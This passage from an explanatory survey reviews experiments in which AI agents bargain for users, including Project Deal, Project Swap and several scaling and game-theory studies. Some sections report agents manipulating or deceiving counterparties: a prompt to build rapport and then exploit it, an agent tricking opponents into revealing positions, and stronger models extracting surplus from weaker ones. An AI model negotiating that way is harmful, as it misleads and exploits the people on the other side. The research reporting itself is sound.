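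This is weaker evidence than it may seem. A 17 to 11 split is compatible with no preference, but also with a fairly strong preference for Opus that so small a group can't confirm. An average near 4 can also hide unfairness, because deals that favour the buyer and deals that favour the seller may cancel out. And the median price was only $12, so participants may not have thought a loss of two or three dollars to a colleague was worth marking down. Still, participants saw all four sets of results side by side before ranking them. Real customers, who would see only one deal, would have even less chance of noticing the difference.

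Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the effect was no longer significant after adjusting for this. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Instructions played a larger role in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), which ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents with participant-designed prompts and found that a warm tone mattered.

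The participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues in a market that the organisers had not made especially competitive. The experiment compared only two models, both from one developer. But its random assignment makes it good evidence that the model caused the better results, at least for this group.

### The same question with books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books, haggled and made deals with each other on what the company calls a trading floor. Each participant also ranked 10 books. Unlike in Project Deal, the researchers could therefore check whether an agent had obtained something its user wanted, rather than relying on prices.

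In the first experiment, each arrangement ran only twice, so a few lucky encounters could have affected the result. The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and the instructions. The model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than its instructions did.

However, Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books matched its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that is wrong about two out of five comparisons can negotiate skilfully for a book its user does not want. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

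### Thirty models and three games

Comparing Opus and Haiku covers only two levels of capability. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how bargaining changes with capability, using more than 30 models and more than 5,000 games. Scaling laws are regular relationships between a model's performance and something developers can increase, such as its size. The researchers varied the agents' capability, the number of agents in a game (up to 10) and how strongly their interests conflicted.

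They measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people give the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. An Elo rating, a method from chess, turns the votes into a score for each model. If R1 and R2 are the ratings of two models, the predicted chance that people prefer the first one is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R2 − R1) / 400))

A 100-point lead in the ratings corresponds to winning 64% of the votes, and a 400-point lead to 91%. The ratings come from outside the games, so they provide a useful measure of capability that doesn't depend on how well a model bargained. But voters may reward a pleasant style as well as sound reasoning. Highly rated models also tend to be newer and to come from different developers, so one cannot tell from a trend across ratings which of their qualities helps in bargaining.

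The models played three games, each over several turns. In item allocation, they divided a set of goods. In treaty bargaining, they negotiated a diplomatic agreement. In participatory budgeting, they decided together how to fund shared projects.

An experimenter needs a standard for a fair result to say that a stronger agent exploits a weaker one. A Princeton thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) uses Nash's solution as the standard for the first two games. Suppose agents A and B are dividing a bicycle, a lamp and a desk, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The three items are worth 60, 30 and 10 points to A, and 10, 40 and 50 points to B. The table compares three possible divisions.

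| A gets | B gets | A's points | B's points | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Bicycle and desk | 30 | 60 | 90 | 1,800 |
| Bicycle and lamp | Desk | 90 | 50 | 140 | 4,500 |
| Bicycle | Lamp and desk | 60 | 90 | 150 | 5,400 |

Nash's solution is the last row, which has the largest product of any division. Suppose two weak agents misread each other's wishes and end up in the first row. If a stronger model takes over for A and steers the talks to the second row, the total rises from 90 to 140. But A then gets 30 points more than under Nash's solution, and B gets 10 fewer than when both agents were weak.

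In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents achieved more in total as their capability rose, but the stronger agents also took more from the weaker ones. They place the shift from fair to exploitative play within the capability range of frontier models at the time. They conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, because the other side can end up worse off even as the total grows.

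Budgeting needs a different standard because everyone benefits from a shared project once someone has paid for it. The thesis uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which those who value a project more pay more towards it. In a simple version, if a project costs 60 and is worth 80 to A and 40 to B, A pays 40 and B pays 20. If A persuades B to pay 35, B still gains 5 from the project but pays 15 more than the standard requires.

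Exploitation was less prominent in this game. When money was scarce, the agents mainly struggled to coordinate. Two agents with 50 units each can fund a project that costs 80 if they both contribute to it, but if they contribute to different projects, neither project gets funded and a stronger agent has little to extract from its partner.

The two versions of the study differ somewhat on treaties. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic treaties. The conference version reports that outcomes were more stable across differences in capability in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Both findings can be true if stronger agents take more than their fair share in treaties but the excess grows only slowly as the capability gap widens. Either way, a model's advantage in dividing goods is a poor predictor of its advantage in a different kind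 of negotiation.

More competition lowered the agents' combined results, as one would expect, because agents can both gain by trading only when they want different things. According to the conference abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, at high levels of competition results no longer consistently rose or fell with capability. A buyer of AI services therefore can't assume that a higher-rated model will get a better deal when interests conflict sharply.

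Most of this work concerns two agents. In early experiments with more than two, the stronger agents could keep their advantage and sometimes increased it. Some did so by forming coalitions, and others by using focal points, which are options that stand out enough that each agent expects the others to choose them. The thesis describes these results as preliminary.

### Longer reasoning

Users can also try to get a better result by letting the same model think for longer. Many models write intermediate text (reasoning tokens) before they reply, and developers can adjust the limit on it. Zhang and colleagues varied this limit and found that more reasoning did not reliably improve bargaining results.

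*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same with a different game and two openly available OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B. In the Bargaining Table game, two players divide items without discussing it first, and both can lose points if they claim the same ones. The larger model scored substantially higher and also raised the two players' combined score, mainly because it made fewer conflicting claims. It kept its advantage even when the prompt told the models to be greedy. Raising the reasoning level improved neither the model's own score nor the combined one.

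Reasoning may still help in negotiation, despite the results of these two experiments. The Bargaining Table involves a single choice and no conversation, which leaves an agent little to work out in a longer chain of thought. The other study's result is harder to dismiss, because its games took several turns. The agents may have lacked information about the other side, which they couldn't get by thinking harder.

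### Larger totals and unequal shares

The price effects in these studies are transfers. When Opus sells a bicycle for $27 more than Haiku would have, the buyer pays $27 more, so the two users together are no richer. Their combined gain changes only if a worthwhile deal happens that would otherwise have failed, or if the bicycle goes to someone who wants it more.

Project Deal offers little evidence that Opus increased the number of deals overall. In the mixed markets, people made about two more deals each with Opus than with Haiku. But the all-Opus market that counted produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199. If better models created more trade, we would expect the all-Opus market to have more deals than the others. Opus users may have made some deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. A comparison based on one market can't settle this, and the number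 of deals doesn't measure how much people valued what they received.

Weak models can reduce the total surplus in a more predictable way. Bergemann and colleagues measured each model's share of the surplus separately from how often it closed deals, and found that strong models performed consistently across cheap and expensive items. Weaker models improved only on high-value items, where the gap between the two sides' limits is wide. An agent that misjudges by $10 can still close a deal when there is $100 of room, but may lose it when there is only $5. Replacing such an agent with a stronger one can therefore benefit both sides, particularly in low-margin trades.

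*GLEE* (2024), a set of economic games for language models that included several versions of Claude, found that no single model gave both the most efficient and the fairest results against all others. The outcome also depended on how well the two models worked together. People who played the same bargaining game did considerably worse than the models in one role and significantly better in the other, a difference that an average score across roles would hide.

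A weaker agent benefits from facing a stronger one if the total they divide grows by more than the other side's share. Suppose two weak agents, A and B, waste 20 of 100 available units and get 40 each. A stronger model then replaces A and recovers the lost 20. B is better off only if the new model takes less than 60. If it takes 65, B gets 35, which is 5 less than before.

In that case B's user has a good reason to get the stronger model too. Two strong agents might split the 100 units evenly, which would give each user 10 more than they had at the start. Everyone can then benefit from the gain in efficiency, but only if they all have access to comparable models. A user who can't afford one, or doesn't notice the difference, stays at 35 units.

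## What explains the stronger model's gains, and when do they vanish?

A user whose agent gets only 35 of 100 units may not need a stronger model. If the opponent wins by holding out longer, the user could tell the weaker agent to hold out too, but that instruction won't help much if the opponent wins by working out what the other side wants. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test these and other explanations, mostly one at a time.

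### Holding out

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, July 2026) compared patience with capability. A buyer and a seller had to agree on how many units of a product to order and the total price. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The two alternated offers for up to ten rounds. Each agent's instructions included both sides' discount factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. A side with a factor of 0.4 lost 60% of a deal's value for each round of delay.

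In one part of the study, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI flagship, bargained with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus, averaged over all patience levels.

| Seller | Buyer is GPT-5.2 | Buyer is GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

Liang and Xu put the effect of capability at about 17 percentage points, the difference between 52.3% and 35.2%. But both sides' models change between those two cells, whereas a user who upgrades changes only their own. The gain from upgrading depends on the user's role and the opponent's model. A buyer who upgrades gains 10.4 points against a seller using GPT-5-mini, but only 2.7 against one using GPT-5.2. A seller who upgrades gains 6.7 points against a buyer using GPT-5-mini and 14.4 against one using GPT-5.2.

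Patience had a larger effect. In the same pairings, buyers got about 67% when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and about 26% when these were reversed. Rubinstein's theory predicts this direction, but the agents stayed closer to an even split than it implies. When each model played itself, patient buyers got 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium, and impatient buyers got 40%, compared with 13%.

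The gap of about 40 points depends on how far apart the researchers set the two discount factors, so it doesn't show that patience always matters more than capability. Liang and Xu also report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in shares and capability for 8%. This evidence is limited because all the factors together explained only about 15% of the variation, and because the figures come from games in which each model played itself, so neither side had a more capable agent.

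A more capable model seems to gain partly by holding out longer. Talks with GPT-5.2 as the seller and GPT-5-mini as the buyer lasted 2.46 rounds on average, compared with 2.03 when they swapped roles. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 as the seller, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini. These profits don't account for delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 0.43 rounds reduces a deal's value by about 4%, so the user still gains substantially. With a factor of 0.4, it reduces the value by about a third, which would cancel the gain.

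Waiting doesn't explain all of the gains. In a five-model tournament that Bergemann and colleagues described in April 2026, OpenAI's o3 won the largest share in both roles, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came second, negotiated for longer. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any of them, but its opening price was high enough that it could make large concessions and still sell well above cost.

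A user can also give an agent a discount factor that differs from the user's real one. When Liang and Xu assumed a real factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more for sellers if the instructions gave 0.9 instead. But with a real factor of 0.9, five of the nine did better for buyers if the instructions gave a lower number. Some agents evidently don't use patience as the theory assumes. The other side also took the stated number as fact, which a real opponent would have no reason to do.

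### The company behind the model

The same study found that the developer mattered about as much as capability. When flagship models from different companies played each other, changing which one was the seller changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best against the other two flagships, with 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. It claimed 82% to 92% for itself in its first offers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, because it tended to respond to offers with a price modestly above its costs.

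Qwen3-Max looked like a strong buyer when it played against itself, taking 91% of the surplus. The matches with other companies' models suggest that much of this came from facing a weak seller. A model's results against itself are therefore a poor guide to how it will do against others.

Liang and Xu conclude that a developer's bargaining style can outweigh capability. But they defined capability by each company's own product tiers, and one company's flagship may be weaker than another's, so some of the apparent effect of the developer could be a difference in capability. The broad pattern remained when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive writing wasn't the main cause.

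### Knowing what the other side wants

When a deal covers several terms, an agent can gain from knowing which ones the other side cares about. If a car buyer badly wants a luxury interior that costs the seller little, the seller should offer it in return for a higher price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (May 2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether models make such trades. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played both the buyer and the seller of a car, with ten terms to settle, including the price, delivery date and warranty.

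The researchers drew each side's preferences at random. In some runs, they gave one or both agents a ranked list of what the other side wanted and advised them to demand something in return for every concession. They scored each agent's result from 0, a deal no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal deal.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
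| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer scored 0.069 higher in completed deals and the seller 0.044 lower. Judging by the spread of the results, the buyer's gain is unlikely to be chance, but the seller's loss could be. More talks also failed, and if those count as 0, the buyer's gain disappears and the seller's loss grows. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the informed seller again did not benefit, but failures did not increase.

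The agents had understood the lists. The researchers used another model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning, and informed buyers' beliefs were more than 70% accurate by the middle of the talks. But when agents moved towards what the other side wanted, they typically gained nothing on their own priorities or did worse on them. Sellers that gave up their preferred car model or interior got about the same price as those that didn't. The final price was much more closely related to the first price anyone proposed than to how much either side cared about price.

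Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name a concession and a demand in return before every offer. Among informed agents, this raised the share of talks that failed from 13% to 20% and brought the deals no closer to the Pareto frontier. In one example, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a better trade-in price, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the trade-in price went back down. Each proposal made sense alone, but together they made no progress toward a deal.

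Because each model played only itself, the study can't show how much of a stronger model's advantage comes from reading its opponent, though it does show that reading an opponent accurately isn't enough. Information may be easier to use when price is the only issue, because an agent that knows the other side's limit knows what to demand. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the entry that claimed the most value tricked opposing agents into revealing their positions.

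### Using a strong position

A good alternative or plenty of time should help an agent only if it bargains accordingly. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four small OpenAI models, each haggling with a copy of itself over a house. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. In an earlier study, people in the same situation typically settled at $230,000.

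To describe how each side's offers changed, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to them:

y = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer in round x. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the offers move between d − b and d + b. The number d is the middle of that range, b is half its width, a sets how quickly the offers move, and c sets when they move. Three measures follow from the curve:

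- The anchor is d, which the researchers also describe as the opening offer.
- Burstiness is the peak speed of concession. It equals a times b, after rescaling both to lie between 0 and 1.
- Rigidity is 1 − 1.32 / (|a|T), where T is the number of rounds. The curve's two sharpest bends are 1.32/|a| rounds apart, so this is the fraction of the talks outside the period of fast concession.

In a six-round negotiation, for example, rigidity is 0.78 if a is 1 and 0.27 if a is 0.3. The name can mislead, because an agent that concedes everything in one jump also scores as highly rigid. The researchers define rigidity differently elsewhere, as the fraction of turns without a concession. Describing d as the opening offer is also doubtful. The median d for human buyers was $230,500, above the sellers' $229,500, so opening offers at those prices would have left nothing to negotiate.

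The final prices are easier to interpret. Shah and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make one side's position strong or weak without changing either limit. For example, a strong seller was told that demand was high and there was no hurry, while a weak seller was told that the economy was in recession and the house had to be sold. The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars for runs in which the agents also had details of the house and its neighbourhood.

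| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A seller in a strong bargaining position should get a higher price than one in a weak position, and a strong buyer should pay less. Only GPT-4.1-mini showed either effect, and only as a buyer. With o4-mini, weak sellers got almost $9,000 more than strong ones. The models also tended to concede faster from strong positions than from weak ones, and o4-mini's buyers made their sharpest concessions when they had the advantage.

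The design may have caused some of this. The buyer's instructions gave $225,000 as its target price, which was exactly the seller's minimum, and that may be why many buyers fixed on that number. Each side also knew only its own situation, so a buyer couldn't exploit a seller's desperation unless the seller revealed it.

These small models are also a poor guide to what stronger ones can do. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students in cases from a negotiation course. And in the supply-chain study, where patience was a number that both sides knew, agents responded strongly to a change in position. Those agents were mostly newer, had exact figures and knew the other side's position, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

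### Warm agents and ruthless ones

Negotiation researchers distinguish between claiming value, which means getting a larger share, and creating value, which means increasing the total. Suppose moving into a flat a month early is worth $500 to a tenant and costs the landlord $100. Agreeing on the earlier date creates $400 of value. Raising the rent by $200 creates no value but lets the landlord claim $200 more.

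Vaccaro and colleagues tested how an agent's manner affects both. In the version of their competition described in March 2025, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated over a chair, a lease and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the entries differed in their instructions, not in model capability. GPT-4.5 rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

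Warm agents closed more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, they also created more value and earned more, but only because they reached agreement more often. Within closed deals, they earned less than colder agents, while dominant agents earned more. For example, an agent that closes 80% of its negotiations and averages 50 units per deal earns 40 units per negotiation, while one that closes half and averages 70 units per deal earns 35.

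MIT Sloan (2026), in its announcement of the final PNAS paper, describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal" that was told to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get everything it could out of the deal. It did well at both claiming and creating value.

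These results don't prove that warmth caused the success, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. Preparation mattered too. The agent with the best combined results was instructed to work out its priorities, its walk-away point and the other side's likely aims before negotiating. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for claiming value and the 99th for creating it.

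In Anthropic's Project Deal and Project Swap, by contrast, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. The findings are compatible because the competition kept the model fixed, so it can't show that instructions matter more than capability. Its entrants could also test and refine their instructions, while Anthropic's participants gave theirs in a short conversation. A weak model may gain more from being told to prepare than a strong one that prepares anyway, though none of these experiments tested that.

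In the supply-chain study, when Liang and Xu stopped agents from sending messages with their offers, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, while the average split barely changed. That fits the competition's finding that friendliness pays off mainly by helping agents reach deals. Some individual shares changed more than the average, such as GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer, which rose from 42% to 51% without messages.

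### Training a model to bargain

If strong models win partly through habits such as a bold opening and slow concessions, smaller models might be able to learn them. Bergemann and colleagues tested this on two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate with itself and trained the small models to imitate selected transcripts. The small models then practised against GPT-4.1, attempting each negotiation eight times. Training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight and discouraged the others.

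Imitation roughly doubled the small models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Practice then brought the deal rate back up but reversed some of the gain in share. The researchers blame the scoring, which did not teach the models to tell a sensible refusal from accepting a bad deal. A model trained this way learns to close deals, including some it should refuse.

The number of parameters stayed the same, so the doubled share shows that bargaining results depend on more than a model's size. After imitation, the models' shares also varied less between cheap and expensive items, even against opponents they had not met in training. This suggests that they learned a general approach rather than just memorising prices. Still, the transcripts came from a more capable model, so imitation may have passed on some of that model's skill as well as its style.

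### Aggressive offers and careful calculation

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google DeepMind, compared language models with people and with a simple program that calculates which offer to make. In each game, three players traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. The players made nine proposals in total and could not send messages.

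The program was a Bayesian agent that kept a probability for each value the other players might place on their chips and updated these probabilities after every response. It chose the offer with the highest expected gain, which is the profit from a trade times the chance that someone accepts it. Suppose it values a blue chip at 90 cents and faces one other player. If it pays a price of p cents per chip, its profit is 90 − p, and the chance of acceptance rises in proportion to p − 10. The expected gain is largest at 50 cents, so it offers one green chip for each blue one. If the other player refuses, they must value a blue chip at more than 50 cents, and the best next offer is 70 cents.

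The Bayesian agents mostly asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused. Groups of these agents still achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain, depending on how many colours were in play. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 54% to 69%, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents achieved 42% to 45%. Both language models date from 2024.

Each group contained only one kind of player, so the Bayesian agents succeeded by creating value, not by taking it from people or language models. They calculated their proposals well, learned from refusals and accepted any trade that made them better off. The language models often gave more chips than they asked for, which won quick acceptance but left them without the chips for better trades later. A Bayesian agent in a group with them might well exploit this, but the experiment didn't test mixed groups.

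Qian and colleagues suspect that training on cooperative conversations makes language models too ready to concede. Liang and Xu doubt that such training is the whole explanation, because models from different companies leaned in different directions in their tests. The Bayesian agent has no general capability, since its designers built it for this one game. Its results suggest that in a well-defined market, a good calculating tool could help a weak model make up some of the difference with a stronger one.

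### When the gap narrows

Part of a strong model's gain comes from opponents that accept deals they should refuse, and software can block such deals. Bergemann and colleagues included negotiations in which no price could benefit both sides. GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss 11.5% of the time when o3 was the buyer, while o3 sold at a loss at most 0.5% of the time against a copy of itself. In the supply-chain study, the weakest tier of models agreed to deals that left one side with a loss in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the flagships in none.

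Bergemann and colleagues found that weaker models win a larger share of the surplus on high-value items, which narrows their gap with stronger models. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 17% of the surplus when its user's limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest. Since o3 stayed between 44% and 50%, the gap shrank from at least 27 points to at most 20. The weaker model's user can still lose more money on high-value items, because 20% of a $500 surplus is $100, while 27% of a $50 surplus is $13.50.

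Strong models can lose their advantage in total surplus when delay reduces the value of a deal. Liang and Xu found that pairs of flagship models captured 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for pairs from the weakest tier, but the flagships took longer to agree. After subtracting the losses from delay, the flagships kept 65.3% and the weakest tier 65.4%. In such cases, users might do better with a limit on the number of rounds than with a more expensive model.

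A good bargaining position can also outweigh the disadvantage of being the weaker model. A GPT-5-mini buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller got a share about seven points below the average for the four pairings. If the effects of capability and patience add up, a patient GPT-5-mini buyer would still get about 60% against an impatient GPT-5.2 seller. That estimate assumes that both agents know which side is patient, because Liang and Xu did not test cases where one side's patience is secret.

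## Does it pay to move first?

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, where two sides take turns making offers, whoever proposes first gets a slightly larger share, and this advantage shrinks as offers come faster. Moving first can be worth much more when the move is an action the other side has to adapt to, such as building a factory or filling a warehouse.

### Stackelberg's market

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 100 minus their total output. If A makes a units and B makes b units, B's profit is b(100 − a − b), which is largest when b = (100 − a)/2. When both firms choose at the same time, each must make its best reply to the other, which happens only when both make 33.3 units. The price is then 33.3, and each firm earns about 1,111. Economists call this the Cournot outcome.

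Now suppose A chooses first and B sees A's output before choosing its own. A knows that B will make (100 − a)/2 units, so A's profit is a(100 − a)/2, which is largest at 50 units. B then makes 25 and the price falls to 25. A earns 1,250 and B earns 625. According to *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced this model to argue that a firm gains from being able to commit to a quantity, and his work may have been the first formal treatment of commitment.

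The two firms are equally skilled, so A's advantage comes entirely from moving first. Compared with moving together, A gains 139 and B loses 486. A's advantage depends on being unable to change its output later. Once B has settled on 25 units, A would rather make 37.5 and earn 1,406. If B expected A to cut back, B would make more than 25 in the first place. If both firms try to commit first and each makes 50, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

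A might be able to commit only to a range of outputs, for example by buying machinery that keeps its output between 40 and 60 units. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* shows that if the available commitments divide the leader's options into consecutive ranges like this one, the leader's profit lies between the Cournot and Stackelberg levels. If they don't divide the options this way, the leader can earn less than its lowest Cournot profit.

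### Committing to odds

A leader can also commit to probabilities instead of a single action. Suppose a buyer's agent receives invoices from a supplier's agent, and checking one costs the buyer 2. The supplier takes 10 from the buyer if it pads an invoice and the buyer doesn't check. If the buyer checks, it pays only the correct amount, and the supplier suffers a penalty of 90 for padding. When both choose at once, the only equilibrium has the buyer checking 10% of invoices and the supplier padding 20% of them, which costs the buyer an average of 2 per invoice. If the buyer instead visibly commits to checking 11%, padding loses the supplier money on average, so the supplier stays honest and the buyer's average cost falls to 0.22 per invoice.

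Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that this kind of leadership never hurts the leader in a two-player game with finitely many actions. The follower must see the leader's probabilities, but not the action drawn from them, and must choose a best reply. If the game has no ties between payoffs, the leader gets at least as much as in any equilibrium of the game where both players move at once. It can commit to the probabilities it would use in that equilibrium, adjusted slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the reply the leader wants. With ties, the leader's payoff may fall anywhere within a range, but that range as a whole is no worse than the range of equilibrium payoffs. Most of these conclusions fail with three or more players, as in a market with several rival sellers.

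### When going second is better

The theorem compares moving first with moving at the same time, not with moving second. In matching pennies, A and B each show heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match while B wins if they differ. If A has to show its coin first, B wins every time. If A can instead commit to a fair toss whose result B can't see, it gets back to even odds. But if A could see B's coin before choosing, it would win every time.

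Price competition often favours the follower too. Suppose the two firms in the earlier market set prices instead of quantities, and customers buy only from the cheaper one. If A goes first and charges 50, B can charge 49.99, sell about 50 units and earn almost 2,500, while A sells nothing. Agents running rival vending machines in the simulation Vending-Bench Arena have similarly undercut each other.

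The follower's advantage is smaller when the products differ and some customers stay with the more expensive one. Suppose the number of units each firm sells is 100 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. The table compares each firm's profit in the three markets.

| What the firms choose | Both move together | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 1,111 | 1,250 | 625 |
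| Price, different products | 2,222 | 2,232 | 2,302 |
| Price, identical products | 0 | 0 | up to 2,500 |

When firms sell different products, the leader sets a higher price than it would if both set prices at the same time, because it knows the follower will then raise its price too. Both firms gain, but the follower gains more by staying slightly cheaper. Von Stengel notes that the players in a simple model of this kind either both want to go first or both want to go second, so they are unlikely to agree on an order. An agent that always rushes to act first will therefore do worse in some markets than it would by waiting.

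### If the follower isn't sure what the leader did

Stackelberg's leader gains only because the follower sees its output. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), Kyle Bagwell showed that even slight doubt about what the follower sees can destroy the advantage. Suppose B sees a report of A's output that is right 99% of the time, and that an error could produce any figure. If B is certain in equilibrium that A will make 50, it should treat any other report as an error and make 25 regardless. But then A gains by cutting its output to 37.5, because B won't react. The same problem arises for every output except 33.3, which is already A's best reply to B's output. So if neither firm randomises, the only equilibrium is the Cournot outcome, which the firms would also reach if they chose their outputs at the same time.

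Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on ruling out randomisation. Suppose A can make only 50 or 33.3 units, and B only 25 or 33.3. In one equilibrium, A makes 50 with 99% probability. B believes any report of 50 and makes 25. A report of 33.3 is equally likely to be true or an error, so B expects the same profit from either amount and makes 25 about half the time. A earns about 1,248 on average, almost the full Stackelberg profit. The Cournot equilibrium still exists, so the advantage depends on which equilibrium the firms expect. Van Damme and Hurkens gave a theoretical argument for selecting the one near Stackelberg's.

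Private information can also restore some of the advantage, as Giovanni Maggi argued in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (1999). If only A knows its own costs, B can't work out A's output in advance, so B has a reason to use the report even if it is sometimes wrong.

### Opening offers between agents

Making an opening offer commits an agent to much less than building a factory does, because the agent can withdraw or improve the offer. The offer might still influence the outcome through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned.

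Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had models haggle against copies of themselves over an item worth 20 to 40 to the seller and 60 to 80 to the buyer. The seller always made the first offer. The researchers measured how closely the ranking of final prices followed the ranking of opening offers, after adjusting both for the two sides' limits. The correlation was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would be a perfect match.

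These correlations don't show that opening is an advantage. An opening offer that is too modest also anchors the price, which hurts the opener. The models in this study often opened at 50 or another round number, whatever the item had cost them. As the gap between the two limits widened, the seller lost its lead even though it still spoke first. The buyer began to get the larger share at a gap of about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini. A seller that doesn't know the buyer's limit can easily ask for too little when there is a lot to gain.

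Experiments that vary the opening offer give better evidence of cause and effect. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini models in a simulated camera market and set the seller's first price at either $550 or $520. The higher opening generally led to a higher final price. When the buyer opened, the average price was lower than in either case. Part of that difference may come from the opening prices the researchers chose for the seller, since a seller that opened at $500 might have gained less from going first.

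Anchoring can also affect agents in a larger market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied a double auction, in which buyers and sellers post prices publicly and can accept one another's. Agents on the same side as the first offer stay close to it because they have to beat it to win a trade. Agents on the opposite side also opened close to it, though no rule required this.

More capable models may resist anchors better. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, as buyers facing GPT-4o sellers that tried to anchor the price. In 35 of the 50 cases examined, o1 reduced the anchor's effect and got a lower price. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,850 and the buyer's target was $1,530. GPT-4o settled at $2,400 and o1 at $1,950. Both models are old now, and Ríos and colleagues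 found strong correlations in newer ones, so better reasoning evidently doesn't remove the pattern altogether.

Whether speaking first helps also depends on what the agents know. When neither side knew the other's limit and both were told to be patient, Deng and colleagues found no strong advantage for the seller, who always spoke first. On average, prices differed from the midpoint between the two limits by no more than about 9% of the gap between them. When both limits were public, the seller's share of that gap rose to about 63% if the agents were patient and 78% if they were in a hurry. But when only the buyer knew both limits, the seller's advantage almost disappeared, even if both agents were in a hurry.

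Because the seller always opened in that experiment, some of its advantage could have come from being the seller. Liang and Xu separated role from order by letting each side open half of the negotiations. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't, a difference of little practical importance. Yet opening payments predicted final payments, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.73 when buyers with high and low demand were analyzed separately. This is probably because an agent's bargaining style affects both its first offer and its later ones. An agent that opens boldly may also make a bold counter-offer when it moves second, so the terms it proposes matter more than the order of offers.

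### The first proposal to arrive

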